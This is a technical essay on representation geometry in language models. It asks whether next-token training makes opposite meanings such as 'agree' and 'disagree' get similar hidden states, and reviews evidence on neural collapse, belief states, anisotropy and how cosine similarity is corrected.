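Premise 1 looks strongest for the word immediately after "agree" or "disagree", but even there it is only approximately true. "I agree to the terms" is normal English, unlike "I disagree to the terms". People do write "I disagree to some extent", though, so a large enough corpus will probably contain "to" after both words. Both support sets would then include "to", but its frequency would differ considerably, so the final hidden states would have to differ too.

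The premise that opposites are followed by the same words fails a few words later. By then the replies also give different reasons, so a model could work out the verdict from "rise" or "fall". But the next word also changes when only one earlier word differs. After "I agree with this claim. Overall, it is", the next word is probably "right", and after "I disagree with this claim. Overall, it is", it is probably "wrong".

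Training rewards the distinction between opposites more at some positions than at others. In the earlier invented example, a model that gave "I agree" and "I disagree" the same final state had a loss about 0.05 higher than a model that distinguished them. Now suppose that "right" follows the agreeing text 90% of the time and "wrong" 10% of the time, with the figures reversed after the disagreeing text. A model with one shared state can do no better than give each word a 50% probability. Its loss is then 0.69 instead of 0.33, an increase of about 0.37, or about seven times the increase in the earlier example.

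With the vector lengths and distances from that example, the separation bound still allows a cosine of 0.998 between the two final states. Premise 1 can therefore be plainly false at a position where the cosine is very high.

Whether the same words follow two opposites therefore depends on the position. In the example, the same words follow "with" in both replies, so distinguishing the replies does little to improve the prediction at that position. It helps much more at the verdict, where the model can still access the earlier words through attention. Premise 3 concerns whether the hidden state at "with" already contains the distinction.

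### Evidence from antonyms

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) found a consistent difference between the vectors of antonyms in the embedding matrices of Google's Gemma 3 models. If similar surroundings had removed that difference, subtracting one antonym's vector from the other's would leave mostly noise. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, the researchers took ten antonym pairs, subtracted one vector from the other within each pair, scaled every difference to length 1 and averaged the results.

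They then measured the cosine between each of these axes and the vectors of 301 words, and compared the results with ratings of the same words from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave similar but somewhat weaker results. The difference between "kind" and "cruel" therefore contains information about kindness that carries over to other words.

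These axes also affect what the models predict. The researchers asked a model which of two antonyms it associated with a word, such as "kind" or "cruel" for "winter". When they moved the vector for "winter" slightly towards "beautiful" on another axis, the model became more likely to answer "kind". The more closely two axes aligned, the more a change along one generally affected answers about the other.

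Two features of the study limit what it shows about premise 1. Scaling every difference to length 1 discards the distance between the antonyms, so antonyms that were very close together could still give a reliable axis. The Gemma models had also been instruction-tuned, so next-token pretraining was not their only training.

No single direction appears to separate every pair of antonyms. Luisto reviews earlier studies and concludes that the answer from the literature is a thorough "no". Kozlowski and colleagues likewise found that their axes were mostly far from parallel. Many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, and many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. "Hot" and "cold" differ in temperature, while "kind" and "cruel" differ in kindness, and these differences needn't lie in the same direction.

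Luisto also trained classifiers to distinguish antonym pairs from synonym pairs. When no word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, logistic regression (a linear method) scored 47–52%, while a small neural network scored 63–85%. A linear method might fail on the differences between word vectors because antonymy is symmetric. If "hot" minus "cold" is an example, "cold" minus "hot" should be one too, but the two differences point in opposite directions, and no flat boundary through the origin can put both on the same side. If this explains the failure, the result is not evidence about whether a linear probe can tell "hot" from "cold".

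Luisto's main finding is a swirl in a two-dimensional plot, with antonyms and synonyms in largely separate parts. He made the plot by applying the UMAP algorithm to the differences between word vectors, together with differences between randomly re-paired words. UMAP flattens high-dimensional data into two dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. The small neural network then scored 85–97% on the flattened data. However, the flattening used the test pairs as well as the training pairs, and the swirl disappeared when he used cosine distance instead of ordinary distance. Luisto has no explanation for the shape, so it is at most a hint that antonymy has a common form.

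Diera and Scherp offer more direct evidence from next-token models. They gave Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "Consider A and B together", with pairs of words in place of A and B, and trained linear probes to classify each pair as synonyms, antonyms, unrelated words, or a general and a more specific term. Antonyms were the easiest relation to recognise in all three models. In Llama, accuracy on antonym pairs reached 98% at the best layer, compared with 74% on synonym pairs. But when they compared the words' hidden states without the surrounding sentences, cosine similarity was close to 1 in the middle layers for both synonyms and antonyms.

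A model that recorded only which words appear in similar contexts would have trouble telling antonyms from synonyms, so Llama's hidden states must contain more than that. But the probe was given both words together and classified the relation between them, so it didn't have to identify "happy" or "sad" on its own. Some of its success may also come from spelling, because many English antonyms differ only by a prefix, like "lucky" and "unlucky".

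None of these studies counts the words that follow "agree" and "disagree" in a training corpus, which would be the most direct test of premise 1. For single words, the premise is probably roughly true if it means only that the lists of possible next words overlap heavily. There is little reason to believe the stricter version, that those next words also occur with the same frequencies.

### Negation and whole sentences

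Negation can create an opposite without changing the main word, and it often changes what can follow. "She is tall" can continue with "too", while "She is not tall" needs "either". A correction starting with "but" is also more likely after "not tall". Still, a full stop can follow "tall" in both sentences, and premise 1 holds at that position.

Older tests show that models can easily place opposites close together in sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole sentences. In *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022) gave 114 models 3,152 problems with three options each. For "I'm guilty", the options were "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". A model passed this problem if its vector for the correct paraphrase, "I'm not innocent", was the closest by cosine similarity to its vector for "I'm guilty".

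Random guessing would give 33.3%, but scores ranged from nearly zero to 93.6%. One of the most downloaded models scored 1.9%, almost always selecting a sentence with the wrong meaning. The weakest models tended to select the option that shared the most words with the original, such as "I'm not guilty", regardless of the negation. The best had received extra training on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

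Most of these models were fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors and didn't learn by predicting the next token, so their scores don't test premise 1. But the scores do show that a model can learn from text in which opposites look alike without placing them together. Models trained to recognise contradictions usually produced vectors that reflected the difference between opposites. Next-token prediction similarly rewards distinguishing opposites wherever they lead to different words.

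Hénot-Mortier's study compares adjectives with their negations in GPT-2, which was trained on next-token prediction, and in BERT and two other models. It uses hidden states from the second-to-last layer. In a two-dimensional plot, the bare adjectives formed one cluster and the negated ones another, so "tall" was grouped with "short". If the models treated negation as a reversal of meaning, "tall" should instead be near "not short", and "short" near "not tall".

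The method may explain part of this seemingly strong evidence that opposites become similar. Hénot-Mortier averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each phrase, so every negated phrase included a state for "not", which by itself would pull these phrases together. The plot also shows only the two directions with the most variation. In GPT-2's full space, "not tall" was slightly closer to "short" than "not short" was to "tall", which is the kind of difference linguists expect.

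For whole sentences, then, premise 1 is most plausible when a sentence has just ended and almost anything could follow, and least plausible when the next word depends on what the sentence asserted.

### Stances across many topics

Agreement and disagreement are harder to assess than single words, because the words that follow them depend on the claim. Someone who agrees that a new road will help local shops may then say that sales will "rise", while someone who agrees that it will harm them may say that sales will "fall".

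Suppose a researcher collects equal numbers of replies to both claims. Within each claim, agreement and disagreement lead to opposite words. When the researcher pools the claims, "rise" follows half of the agreements and half of the disagreements, and so does "fall", even though anyone who knew the claim could tell the stances apart from a single word.

Averaging hidden states over many claims to get category means involves the same kind of pooling. Differences that change sign from one claim to the next largely cancel out of the contrast direction A − D, while differences that are the same for every claim remain. The verdict remains, for example, because "right" tends to follow agreement and "wrong" tends to follow disagreement, whatever the claim. Premise 1 can therefore be roughly true of agreement and disagreement on average, at positions where people give reasons, but false of almost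 every matched pair of replies in the same data.

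## What trained models keep beyond the next token

Much the same words follow "I agree with" and "I disagree with", but the verdict a few words later depends on which phrase the speaker used. If premise 3 is right and hidden states keep only what is needed to predict the next token, the state at "with" should contain almost no trace of the speaker's stance.

The premise has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, full neural collapse, the state depends only on which token came next in the training text, so every context before "the" has the same state. In the weak version, the state depends only on the model's probabilities for the next token. Evidence against full collapse is easy to find. The weak version is harder to test and matters more for opposites, because opposite stances would still be indistinguishable if they affected only later words.

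### How far collapse goes in practice

Wu and Papyan (2024) ran an early large test in *Linguistic Collapse*, training 230 small transformers, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on the TinyStories children's stories. They treated each of the 29,233 tokens as a class and compared the last-layer states of all the contexts that preceded it. None of the usual conditions for collapse described earlier were met, and training lasted at most ten epochs. Similar contexts also led to different tokens. For example, over half of the sequences began with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continued with a comma.

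The models collapsed only partially. In larger models and after longer training, the hidden states of contexts with the same next token were closer together, relative to the distances between different tokens' mean states, and the means were spread more evenly over a sphere. Full collapse also requires the unembedding vectors to line up with the means and the cosines between the means to become equal. The unembedding vectors did not line up, and the cosines varied more as the models grew.

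Wu and Papyan's measure of scatter may exaggerate how much further larger and better-trained models collapse. If such models always collapsed further, the worry about opposites would grow as models improve. The measure divides the variance of the states by the fourth power of the distance between two means. Doubling the length of every vector would cut it to a quarter without changing any angle or relative distance, and the means did get longer in wider models and with more training. Abrahao (2026) reports in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that a similar measure produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of that paper.

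In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao and colleagues made collapse much easier to reach by building three artificial languages in which each context has exactly one next token and training small transformers on them for 10,000 epochs.

The simplest language has two colours and four shapes. Each input consists of a unique ID number, a shade of a colour and a variant of a shape, such as "768 dark-red small-circle". The correct next token for that input is "red-circle". There are 800 inputs and eight possible answers. Because each answer is a separate token, the labels don't indicate that "red-circle" has more in common with "red-square" than with "blue-star".

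The researchers measured the similarity of the models' states for every pair of inputs by taking inner products of the last-layer states, then correlated the results with two hypothetical similarity matrices. The semantic matrix counts shared attributes, so two red circles score 2, a red circle and a red square score 1, and a red circle and a blue star score 0. The collapse matrix gives 1 to pairs with the same next token and 0 to all other pairs.

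Early in training, the hidden states closely followed the semantic matrix, with a correlation near 1 in some models. That correlation then fell, while the correlation with the collapse matrix kept rising. Both changes were strongest in the largest models, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the early grouping by colour and shape.

The other two languages are closer to real ones. In the second, sentences follow a fixed template, and the subject's and verb's classes together determine which objects can come next. In the third, sentences have a nested structure marked by brackets, and the last word must belong to the same category as an earlier word whose position depends on that structure. Semantic structure again peaked early and then weakened, but less completely than in the first language. In the third language, traces of it remained after 10,000 epochs, especially in models with few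 dimensions.

Zhao and colleagues explain the early peak with a simplified model, in which a context's state is the sum of its tokens' vectors, rescaled to length 1. All red inputs share the vector for "red", so any training example that changes this vector moves all of them. If each label has m inputs and training starts from a nearly balanced state, the first gradient step moves each label's states towards a mixture of the output vectors, with weights given by

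I + m BᵀB.

I is the identity matrix, and each entry of BᵀB is the number of attributes that two labels share. With 100 inputs per label, the states for red circles move with weight 201 towards "red-circle", weight 100 towards each of the four labels that share one attribute with it, and weight 0 towards the other three. Later, the unique ID numbers let the model place every input separately. The paper proves that the best arrangement then depends only on the labels.

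This fills part of the gap left by the theorems about free context vectors, which ignore the input text. But the same mechanism would probably place opposites such as "I do agree" and "I do not agree" close together early in training, because they share most of their words.

A model can also lose the semantic arrangement and keep the information. Under full collapse, the eight labels in the colour and shape language have equally spaced vectors, with a cosine of −1/7 between any two. If the vectors have length 1, every red input has an inner product of 1/7 with the average of the red vectors, and every blue input has one of −1/7. A linear probe can therefore identify the colour every time. Collapse removes the extra similarity between red inputs with different labels, along with details that the label doesn't reveal, such as whether the red was dark or light. The stance at "with" is more like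 the shade than the colour, because the next token reveals little about the stance.

Two features of these experiments limit what they show about ordinary language models. The transformers saw the same inputs thousands of times, whereas developers train language models mostly on fresh text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the same stages would appear with fresh data. The models also made only one prediction per input, at the end of the sequence, so training could not reward them for keeping information that helps predict later tokens. That reward is the main reason to expect premise 3 to fail.

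### Variance in pretrained models

Abrahao measured collapse in 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each common token in a collection of Wikipedia articles, Abrahao gathered the second-to-last layer's hidden states for the contexts that preceded it. A clustering algorithm then sorted the tokens into ten categories by their mean states. This grouping splits the total variance of the hidden states exactly into three parts.

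| Source of variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts with the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different next tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories of next token | 4–12% | 28% |

The first row accounts for most of the variance in every model, whereas under full collapse it would be zero. GPT-2 XL is an outlier because its category means lie almost on one line. The shares show no consistent trend with model size, so these models provide no evidence that larger models are closer to collapse.

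The "categories" are groups of next tokens, which partly correspond to parts of speech. If two contexts come before the same token but differ in stance, that difference would fall in the first row, along with every other difference between them. So the 4–12% in the last row is not the share of variance that separates agreement from disagreement.

These results rule out full collapse, but the weak version of premise 3 could still be true. Suppose "with" comes next in two contexts, and a model gives it a probability of 90% in one and 10% in the other. The two hidden states must differ even if they contain only the information needed to predict the next token.

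Abrahao proves a minimum for this kind of variation. If a category contains just two tokens, a and b,

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

D is the average squared distance of the states from their mean, and q̄ is the average probability of a, given that the next token is a or b. I is the average information the context gives the model about which of the two comes next, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the unembedding vectors of a and b.

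In the earlier invented example of "with" and "that", I is about 0.05 and D must be at least 0.08 if "I agree" and "I disagree" are equally common. The separation bound gives a higher minimum, about 0.21, but applies to only two states, whereas Abrahao's bound covers any number of contexts at once.

Abrahao tested a stricter form of this inequality on the log-odds of 286 pairs of tokens in four models, and it held in every case. The variance of the log-odds was typically 21 times the minimum the inequality requires. The inequality therefore explains why collapse can't be complete when predictions depend on context, but not why the variance is so large.

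Abrahao interprets the variance in the first row of the table as stored context. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In categories where the choice of token depended more on context, the token means were also further apart, with correlations of 0.58–0.85 wherever there were more than ten categories. The total variance within a category showed no such relationship. Some of the remaining variance could help with later predictions, and some could be of no use to the model.

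These models also changed differently during training from the models trained on artificial languages. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6%. It later rose by a factor of 1.5–1.8 in four of the six sizes studied. In OLMo-2 1B, a model from another family with public checkpoints, the share was 20% after about a billion tokens of training, 8% after 21 billion, 12% after 1.3 trillion and 11% after 4 trillion.

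The early peak resembles the one Zhao and colleagues found, but it is not followed by a steady decline towards collapse. The comparison is loose, because Abrahao's categories come from the next tokens and Zhao and colleagues' come from the inputs. Still, the result is evidence against the view that ordinary pretraining ends the way training on the artificial languages did.

### Why a model might need more than the next-token probabilities

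A language model makes a prediction at every position of a text, and two contexts with identical next-token probabilities can require different predictions later. The model can therefore benefit from keeping information about the context that it doesn't need for the next token, which a model that predicted only one token and then stopped could discard. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies this with artificial processes whose rules are known exactly.

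Their simplest example generates a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which of the three steps comes next. At best, the reader can assign a probability to each step, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state. After each new token, the reader multiplies the probability of each step by the chance that it would have produced that token, moves the result to the following step, and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1.

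| Text so far | Next step is the fixed 0 | Next step is the fixed 1 | Next step is the random bit | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| "1" | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| "10" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "01" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| "100" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "010" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both "10" and "01". Because the two contexts have the same support set and frequencies, the weak version of premise 3 implies that they have the same hidden state. But if the next token is 0 in both cases, the token after that must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A model that could no longer tell the two histories apart could do no better than guess, and its loss on that token would be 0.69 instead of zero.

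"I agree with" and "I disagree with" have a similar relationship, because the verdict comes later.

This shows that the model needs access to the distinction, but not that it must store the distinction at every position. A recurrent neural network reads a text one token at a time and passes on only its current state, so it would have to keep the stance in that state. A transformer can use attention to look back at the word "disagree" when it reaches the verdict, so its state at "with" doesn't have to contain the stance. Shai and colleagues therefore say the implication is much less obvious for transformers than for recurrent networks, and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

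Still, training can shape a hidden state to help predict tokens beyond the next one, because later positions use earlier hidden states through attention. Training on an error in predicting the verdict therefore changes how the model computes the states at "disagree" and "with". The state at "with" could come to summarize the stance if that made the verdict easier to predict. Such a summary might be useful when the stance isn't stated in a single word. Detecting sarcasm, for example, may take several layers, and later positions could then use the result instead of recomputing it.

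### What small transformers keep

Shai and colleagues tested their hypothesis on a process called Random-Random-XOR. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third bit, which is 0 if the first two are equal and 1 if they differ. If the position in the cycle is known, the prediction after the first bit is 50/50 whether that bit was 0 or 1, because the second bit is random. One step later, the model needs the first bit to predict the third.

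The process has 36 possible belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. The researchers trained a transformer on next-token prediction alone, then used linear regression to try to recover the belief state from its hidden states. The regression did poorly on every individual layer, including the final one, but it did well when the researchers joined the hidden states of all layers at one position into one long vector.

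They then found that distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but only weakly matched the differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The close match mainly confirms that the regression worked, because the researchers had fitted it to the true belief states. The weak match with next-token probabilities is more informative, since it shows that those probabilities alone couldn't account for what the regression recovered.

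Joining the layers also gives the regression more inputs, which makes a good fit easier. But the fit improved as the transformer's predictions improved during training, so the extra inputs probably don't fully explain it. The result counts against the weak version of premise 3 for the network as a whole, but supports it for the final layer, where the transformer had lost distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token.

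In this experiment, a researcher who fitted a linear probe to each layer separately would have wrongly concluded that the transformer didn't represent the belief states. A failed probe at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a distinction.

A model doesn't need to represent belief states linearly to predict well. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the Random-Random-XOR task perfectly without doing so. They found the linear arrangement in transformers trained by gradient descent, but didn't test whether those transformers use the belief states to make predictions.

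They ran the same analysis on another process, Mess3, and found the belief states in the final layer alone. But for Mess3, the belief states and the next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so this result can't distinguish premise 3 from the alternatives.

Ray, Riechers and Shai, of the research group Simplex, avoided this problem by mixing two versions of Mess3. Each sequence came entirely from one version, and the model had to work out which. The correct belief state now has six probabilities, three for each version. Because they must sum to 1, they can vary in five dimensions. The next-token distribution covers three tokens, so it can vary in only two dimensions.

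A linear map from the hidden states recovered the belief states for new sequences with an R² of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. This time the final layer still contained more information than the transformer needed to predict the next token, even though the weak version of premise 3 should be most accurate there.

The tiny vocabulary probably made this possible. With three tokens, at most two directions of the final hidden state can affect the prediction, so the model can use the rest to store other information. A language model usually has many more tokens than dimensions, so its final layer has less room to store a stance that doesn't yet affect the next word, except by changing the scores of very unlikely tokens.

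In other respects, the mixture resembles agreement and disagreement quite well. The source of a sequence is fixed at the start, and the tokens gradually reveal it. Ray and colleagues give similar examples from ordinary text, such as who is speaking or a story's genre. The stance of a reply could be another example, since it usually stays the same throughout but affects some next words and not others.

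A large language model may not represent the belief state for a text as completely as these small transformers do for their training data. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, they expect the full belief state to need more dimensions than the model has, so the model would have to compress it. We don't yet know which distinctions would survive. Stance seems a good candidate because it strongly affects later words such as "right" and "wrong", but experiments on artificial processes can't confirm that it survives.

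### Which layers and positions collapse can reach

At each layer of a transformer, attention reads the output of the layer below, at the current position and all earlier ones. In a model with 32 layers, later positions can therefore read the outputs of the first 31 layers at any earlier position, but not the output of layer 32, so premise 3 has a clear rationale only for the final layer.

Abrahao's variance shares come from the layer before the last, which later positions can still attend to, so they don't show how much variance remains in the final hidden state. Abrahao repeated part of the analysis at the final layer, where the link between the spread of token means and the information needed to choose between tokens also held in three of four models. The exception was GPT-2, where a few extreme dimensions dominate the last layer.

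Zhao and colleagues compared the layers of models trained on their artificial languages and found that the arrangement by next token was generally strongest in the later layers. In the colour and shape language, inputs that shared an attribute could remain more similar in the early and middle layers, even as the final layer moved towards collapse. In the two more complex languages, the upper layers were often organised by both input meaning and next token, so the change from one to the other doesn't happen at a single depth.

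Evidence from models trained on natural language is consistent with this. *Future Lens* (2023), which Shai and colleagues cite, found that hidden states predict tokens beyond the next one most accurately somewhere in the middle layers.

Whether opposite meanings can be distinguished in the hidden states depends as much on the token position as on the layer. The table compares the text "I disagree with this claim. Overall, it is" and the same text with "agree" in place of "disagree". Its entries follow from the architecture and ordinary English, and are not measurements.

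| Position | Final layer | Earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| "disagree" | Similar next words may bring the opposites close together, but the word's own embedding still tends to separate them | Should distinguish the opposites, because later positions can read the stance from here |
| "with" | The next words are nearly the same, so the case for collapse is strongest | May contain the stance, but later positions can also read it directly from "disagree" |
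| The final "is" | Must distinguish the opposites to predict "wrong" or "right" | Must supply the stance before the last layer has finished its computation |

The argument that opposite meanings collapse into similar hidden states is also strong at the full stop after "claim". Researchers often use the hidden state at the end of a sentence to represent the whole sentence. If they take it from the final layer, they test the argument at one of the places where it is most likely to be true. Similar states there wouldn't show that the states are also similar at "disagree", in the middle layers, or where the model outputs its verdict.

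## Why opposites can score high on cosine similarity

Premise 4 begins with two categories whose mean hidden states point in nearly the same direction. In a trained model, the cosine similarity between agreement and disagreement may well be above 0.9, but in some layers two randomly chosen words score just as high. A high score is therefore informative only if we know how much of it comes from something the opposites share with each other but not with all other text. Whether next-token training causes the similarity is a separate question.

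### How a shared component hides a reversal

Let e₀ and e₁ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and suppose the two category means are

A = 10e₀ + e₁ and D = 10e₀ − e₁.

The means A and D are exact opposites along e₁, but they share a component of length 10 orthogonal to it. Their inner product is therefore 100 − 1 = 99, and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting D from A cancels the shared component and leaves 2e₁, so a linear probe can still use the opposite signs along e₁ to distinguish them.

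More generally, any two means can be written as A = s + d and D = s − d, where s is their midpoint and d is half the contrast. If s and d are perpendicular,

cos(A, D) = (‖s‖² − ‖d‖²) / (‖s‖² + ‖d‖²).

The cosine depends only on the ratio of the lengths of s and d. It is 0 if they are equally long, 0.80 if s is three times as long as d, 0.98 if s is ten times as long, and 0.998 if s is thirty times as long. It is negative only if d is longer than s.

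Agreement and disagreement can have a cosine of 0.98 and still be less similar to each other than to an unrelated category. Suppose a third category, such as weather reports, has the mean 10e₀ + e₂, where e₂ is perpendicular to both other vectors. Its cosine with agreement is 100/101, or 0.99, so agreement is closer to weather reports than to disagreement. The cosine between the opposites is not enough to show this.

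Real models can have shared components of a similar relative size. According to *Attention Mean Fields*, token-type means in GPT-2's last layer typically deviate from the overall average by only 0.3 times that average's length. If two of these means deviated in unrelated directions, their cosine would be about 0.92. If a reversal of meaning made them deviate in exactly opposite directions, it would still be about 0.83. A large shared component could also explain why Diera and Scherp found cosines close to 1 for both synonyms and antonyms in the middle layers.

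### Two traps in subtracting the shared component

The obvious solution is to subtract the shared component before computing the cosine. The result then depends heavily on which vector one subtracts.

One trap is to subtract the joint mean of the two categories. If they are the same size, this mean is M = (A + D)/2, and

A − M = (A − D)/2, D − M = −(A − D)/2.

After centring, the means A and D become exact opposites, so their cosine is −1 whenever A and D differ at all. If someone labels 200 texts at random, half "agreement" and half "disagreement", the two means will differ slightly by chance, and centring will still give a cosine of −1. The same happens with groups of unequal size, because the imbalance changes the lengths of the centred vectors but not their directions.

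Having more categories reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If examples are randomly assigned to K equal-sized categories, centring gives an average cosine between categories of about −1/(K − 1), which is also the value that neural collapse predicts. With five categories, the average would be about −0.25 by chance.

The length of the contrast is more informative than its cosine after centring. If individual states typically lie 10 from their mean, the contrast between two random groups of 100 texts each has a length of about 10 × √(2/100) = 1.4. A permutation test compares the real contrast with random ones without assuming a value for the scatter. It shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled contrast is at least as long as the real one. The contrast can also be computed separately on two halves of the data. The cosine between the two results is zero on average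 if the labels are random, and a real difference between the categories makes it positive.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) found in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* that subtracting group averages directly from pairs of sentences can create spurious signals. They instead removed only each state's component along the average, and built the averages from sentences outside the comparison.

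The other mistake is to subtract a neutral baseline and assume that what remains is specific to each category. Suppose the baseline is the mean state for encyclopedia articles. Unlike those articles, agreement and disagreement are both replies, usually in the first person and about someone else's claim. After the subtraction, their means might be 3e₁ + e₂ and 3e₁ − e₂, where e₁ now stands for "replying to a claim" and e₂ for the stance. Their cosine is 8/10, or 0.80, which is still high only because both differ from encyclopedia articles in similar ways.

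Both traps can occur with the same data. Suppose the original means are A = 10e₀ + 3e₁ + e₂ and D = 10e₀ + 3e₁ − e₂.

| Vector subtracted from both means | What it might represent | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.98 |
| 10e₀ | Mean state for encyclopedia articles | 0.80 |
| 10e₀ + 2e₁ | Mean state for replies that ask for clarification | 0 |
| 10e₀ + 3e₁ | Joint mean of agreement and disagreement | −1 |

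The contrast direction is 2e₂ in every row, and the model can distinguish the stances equally well in each. A published cosine between opposites therefore means little unless the researchers also report what they subtracted before computing it.

### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

Hidden states in real models tend to point in similar directions whatever the text. This tendency, called anisotropy, accounts for much of the shared component. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it as the average cosine similarity between the states of randomly chosen words from different contexts. Without anisotropy, this average would be zero. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last of the 12 layers.

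How to interpret a cosine between two hidden states depends on the average cosine between the states of random words in the same layer. In Ethayarajh's example, a word's states in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. If the average for random words is 0, the word has almost the same state in every context, but if that average is 0.99, the word's states differ from one another more than those of unrelated words do.

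The shared component also turned out to be surprisingly narrow. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine between two states u and v into one term for each coordinate i:

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates contributed about 97% of it. In the eleventh layer of another model, XLNet, a single coordinate contributed over 99%. They call these coordinates rogue dimensions.

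Rogue dimensions affect both the average cosine similarity and which pairs look similar. In GPT-2's last layer, cosines computed without three of the coordinates explained only 23% of the variance in the original cosines. In BERT's eleventh layer, cosines computed without just one coordinate explained only 5%. The cosine between two opposites in such a layer could therefore mostly reflect one to three of the 768 coordinates.

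The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity may have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates changed them very little. The mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

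The rogue dimensions responded most strongly to full stops, to the first position in a text, or to both. Anyone who represents a sentence by its last hidden state is often using the state at a full stop. The states for "I agree with this claim." and "I disagree with this claim." could therefore have a high cosine similarity just because both sentences end in full stops, and the same is true of two unrelated sentences.

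### Corrections and what they assume

Several corrections try to remove the effect of anisotropy, and each makes an assumption about which differences matter.

| Correction | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random-pair baseline | Subtracts the average cosine of unrelated pairs | The unrelated pairs match the opposites in layer, position and type of text |
| Independent mean | Subtracts the average state over a broad sample of other text | The unwanted component is the same for every text |
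| Standardising | Subtracts the mean of each coordinate and divides by its standard deviation | Coordinates that vary a lot shouldn't count for more |
| Removing top components | Subtracts the mean and deletes the few directions with the most variance | Those directions don't contain the contrast of interest |
| Whitening | Rescales every direction to have the same variance | Small variations matter as much as large ones, and the sample is big enough to estimate them |
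| Causal inner product | Weights directions by how much they affect the scores of vocabulary tokens | Differences in the scores of all tokens matter equally |

Ethayarajh used the first correction. In the 0.98 example, it gives 0.98 − 0.99 = −0.01, which shows that the opposites are less similar than unrelated categories. But identical states would score only 0.01, so the corrected number is small in either case and has to be compared with its maximum, which is 1 minus the baseline.

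Timkey and van Schijndel compared several of the other corrections by checking how well the corrected cosines matched human ratings of word similarity. Standardising worked best, improving the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have large averages and also vary greatly from token to token. Removing top components was less reliable and didn't help in GPT-2's final layer, no matter how many they removed. The ratings were for word pairs in general, so these results don't show which correction is best for opposites.

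Removing top components is especially risky for opposites. If a dataset contains only agreement and disagreement, and the two differ strongly, the direction with the most variance may be the one that separates them. Removing it would make the opposites look identical. Standardising could similarly weaken the contrast if the contrast lay along a single, highly variable coordinate.

Whitening measures the distance between two states x and y as

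d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. A difference counts for more if it lies in a direction where states rarely vary. That could reveal a small contrast between opposites, but it also magnifies noise and differences in wording.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) introduces the causal inner product. It is designed to make concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, perpendicular, which the ordinary inner product doesn't guarantee. In practice, they compute it from the covariance matrix C of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. For two final hidden states, the causal inner product is h₁ᵀCh₂, and the corresponding cosine equals the correlation between the two states' token scores.

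This method ties similarity to the model's output, which seems the right standard for a next-token model, but opposites can still score very high. If only the scores for "with" and "that" differed between "I agree" and "I disagree", and the other 50,000 tokens scored the same after both, the correlation would be almost exactly 1. Unrelated contexts may also correlate, because common words usually score higher than rare ones in any context. The method gives no extra weight to the few words on which opposites differ, and it is directly linked to the output only at the final layer.

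### What recent measurements find

In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) tested some of these corrections on sentences about related properties, such as "The object is hot" and "The object is cold". The 1,200 sentences are in five languages and cover 40 properties in ten domains. The tests used four next-token models with roughly three to five billion parameters, from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

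With uncorrected cosines averaged over each sentence, sentences mainly grouped by language. Sentences about the same property should have the highest cosine, followed by those about different properties in the same domain, and then those from different domains. Only two layers across all four models kept these three groups in that order without overlap. After Godoy Ortiz removed the top five components (eight for Pythia), the expected order appeared in 19% of Gemma's layers, 21% of Pythia's, 59% of Llama's and 76% of Qwen's.

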